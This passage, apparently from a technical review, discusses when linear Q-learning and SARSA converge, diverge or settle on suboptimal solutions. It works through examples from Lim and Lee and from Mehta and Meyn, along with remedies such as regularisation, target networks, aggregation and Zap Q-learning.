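*Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation* (Lim and Lee, 2025) gives an example with one state, one weight, rewards of 0.5 and 0.48 and a discount factor of 0.99. The equation has no solution, one solution or several, depending on the exploration rate ε. The target also uses the ε-greedy policy, so this is SARSA's equation, not Q-learning's. Direct calculation shows that when both rewards in such a problem are positive, the equation can lack a solution only if the agent takes the action with the lower estimate at least half the time. The example therefore gives no reason for concern about ordinary exploration rates.

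A second example by Lim and Lee, with rewards of −0.1 and −0.78, does use Q-learning's greedy target. For ε below about 0.1, the only solution gives the worse policy, and Q-learning converges to it. More exploration adds a solution that gives the optimal policy, but that solution repels the weights, so Q-learning cannot converge to it.

### Bounded weights with more than one destination

A solution need not be unique, even when the features can represent the optimal values exactly. Mehta and Meyn show this with an example in which an agent minimises costs, with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.75. The two features of each state-action pair are its optimal value under the real costs and its optimal value under an invented cost function.

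| State and action | Real cost | Invented cost |
|---|---|---|
| State 0, action 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| State 0, action 1 | 1.03 | 4.49 |
| State 1, action 0 | 2.34 | 0.83 |
| State 1, action 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The weights (1, 0) give the correct values, and their greedy policy always takes action 1. The weights (0, 1) give the values for the invented costs, and their greedy policy takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1. The real and invented costs agree on these two state-action pairs. An agent that follows this second policy finds no error in its estimates, because they are wrong only about actions it does not take.

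The wrong estimates are expensive. By direct calculation from the published transition probabilities, the second policy has a total discounted cost of 6.56 from state 0 and 3.68 from state 1, compared with 2.92 and 1.92 for the optimal one. (The paper prints 3.56 for the first of these numbers where it lists the features, but its own data give 6.56.)

A little exploration doesn't remove the bad solution. With ε = 0.001 and κ₀ = 20, the solution moves only to (0.0076, 0.9942) and still attracts nearby weights. Mehta and Meyn ran Q-learning 500 times for 5,000 steps each, starting from the weights (0.5, 0.6), which they chose so that about half the runs would approach each solution. Gopalan and Thoppe had already found several attractors under an epsilon-greedy policy. The new result shows that multiple attractors can persist under the tamed policy for every small enough ε and large enough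 κ₀, the settings that guarantee bounded weights.

With purely random exploration, the same problem has only the correct solution, and the weights converge to it from every starting point. The exploration that causes divergence in Baird's example leads to the optimal policy here. Mehta and Meyn know of no theory that explains this success. They suggest running the algorithm several times, estimating the performance of each resulting policy and keeping the best.

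With a single weight, Mehta and Meyn prove that Q-learning under the tamed policy converges almost surely to one of finitely many solutions, though which one can depend on chance. The proof does not extend to two weights, because the mean updates could then follow a closed loop, and with more weights the motion could be more complicated. They give examples in which the weights converge to the wrong point, but none in which the weights circulate for ever.

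### Conditions that guarantee a single point

Melo and colleagues' 2008 paper has separate theorems for Q-learning and SARSA. The first, on Q-learning, gives a condition for convergence under a fixed exploration policy. Let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over the pairs the agent visits, and let Σ*(w) be the same average with the greedy action for w replacing the agent's. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²* describes the original theorem as requiring Σ − γ²Σ*(w) to be positive definite for every w. In effect, the agent's own actions had to cover the features about as well as any greedy policy would.

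The 2026 correction makes the theorem's condition stricter. If all feature vectors have the same length, the discount factor must now be below 0.707, which excludes most practical settings.

A short calculation shows where such a number can come from. For two weight vectors w and w′, let e = w − w′. The two maxima in the target differ by at most the larger of |x₁ᵀe| and |x₂ᵀe|, where x₁ belongs to the greedy action for w and x₂ to the greedy action for w′. Since these actions can differ, a simple bound on the squared difference needs both terms, and the mean updates bring w and w′ closer together if

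eᵀΣe > γ² eᵀ[Σ*(w) + Σ*(w′)]e.

This holds for all pairs of weights if Σ − 2γ²Σ*(w) is positive definite for every w. When all features have length 1, the diagonal entries of Σ sum to 1, and so do those of Σ*(w). The condition then requires 2γ² < 1, or γ < 0.707. The condition is far from necessary for convergence. Tabular Q-learning converges for every γ below 1, but a table with two equally likely actions meets the condition only for γ below 0.5.

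Lim and Lee give a condition that does include tables. They treat Q-learning as a switching system in which the maximum selects one of finitely many greedy policies, each with its own matrix A. Switching between stable systems can produce instability, so they require more than the stability of each matrix. In every row of every matrix, the diagonal entry must be negative and larger in absolute value than the sum of the other entries' absolute values. If two sets of weights differ most in one weight, the row for that weight ensures that the difference shrinks. All paths of the mean update therefore approach one another, and Q-learning converges to a unique solution. The proof assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution. The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of features grows, and the policy at the solution may still be suboptimal.

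### Changing the algorithm or the features

Adding a penalty that shrinks the weights by αηw at each step makes Lim and Lee's condition hold for any features, if η is large enough. With p features, each smaller than 1/√p in absolute value, any η above 3 is enough. But the penalty changes the solution. If the features in the one-weight example are 0.4 and 0.8, both rewards are 1 and the agent picks each action half the time, an η of 3.1 gives estimates of 0.08 and 0.16, while the true values are both 10. An η just above 0.032 would prevent divergence in this case.

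DQN computes its targets with an older copy of its weights, called a target network. If the copy stays fixed until the new weights fit its targets completely, the method becomes approximate value iteration. Lim and Lee give examples in which this procedure converges but Q-learning does not, and examples of the reverse. In the original one-weight example with equal exploration and rewards of 1, each complete round changes a positive weight from w to 1.08w + 0.6, so the weight still diverges. A target network also cannot produce a solution when the projected Bellman equation has none. Mehta and Meyn note that combining a target network with truncation, which limits the size of the estimates, prevents divergence, but that the convergence claim in that work covers only tables.

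Restricting the features gives a stronger guarantee. If the designer divides the state-action pairs into bins and gives each bin a single weight, the method only averages targets, as in the aggregation that Bertsekas favours. Discounting then shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of estimates. Researchers proved in the 1990s that Q-learning converges with such features. According to Mehta and Meyn, more recent work also bounds the performance of the resulting policy in terms of the choice of bins, which few other convergence results do. However, the agent cannot distinguish between pairs in the same bin.

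Zap Q-learning allows general features but multiplies each update by a matrix, an estimate of the inverse of the mean update's derivative. In the continuous-time limit, the mean update shrinks exponentially as the weights evolve. The algorithm has worked well in experiments, but it inverts a matrix at every step, and nobody has verified all the conditions of its convergence theorem for Q-learning with linear features.

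Baird's remedy was to follow the gradient of the mean squared Bellman error, the average squared difference between each estimate and its expected target. This requires knowing or separately estimating the expected features of the next pair. Mehta and Meyn prove that the weights of this method also stay bounded under the tamed policy. In their two-state problem, however, the method again has two resting points, and a run can end at either.
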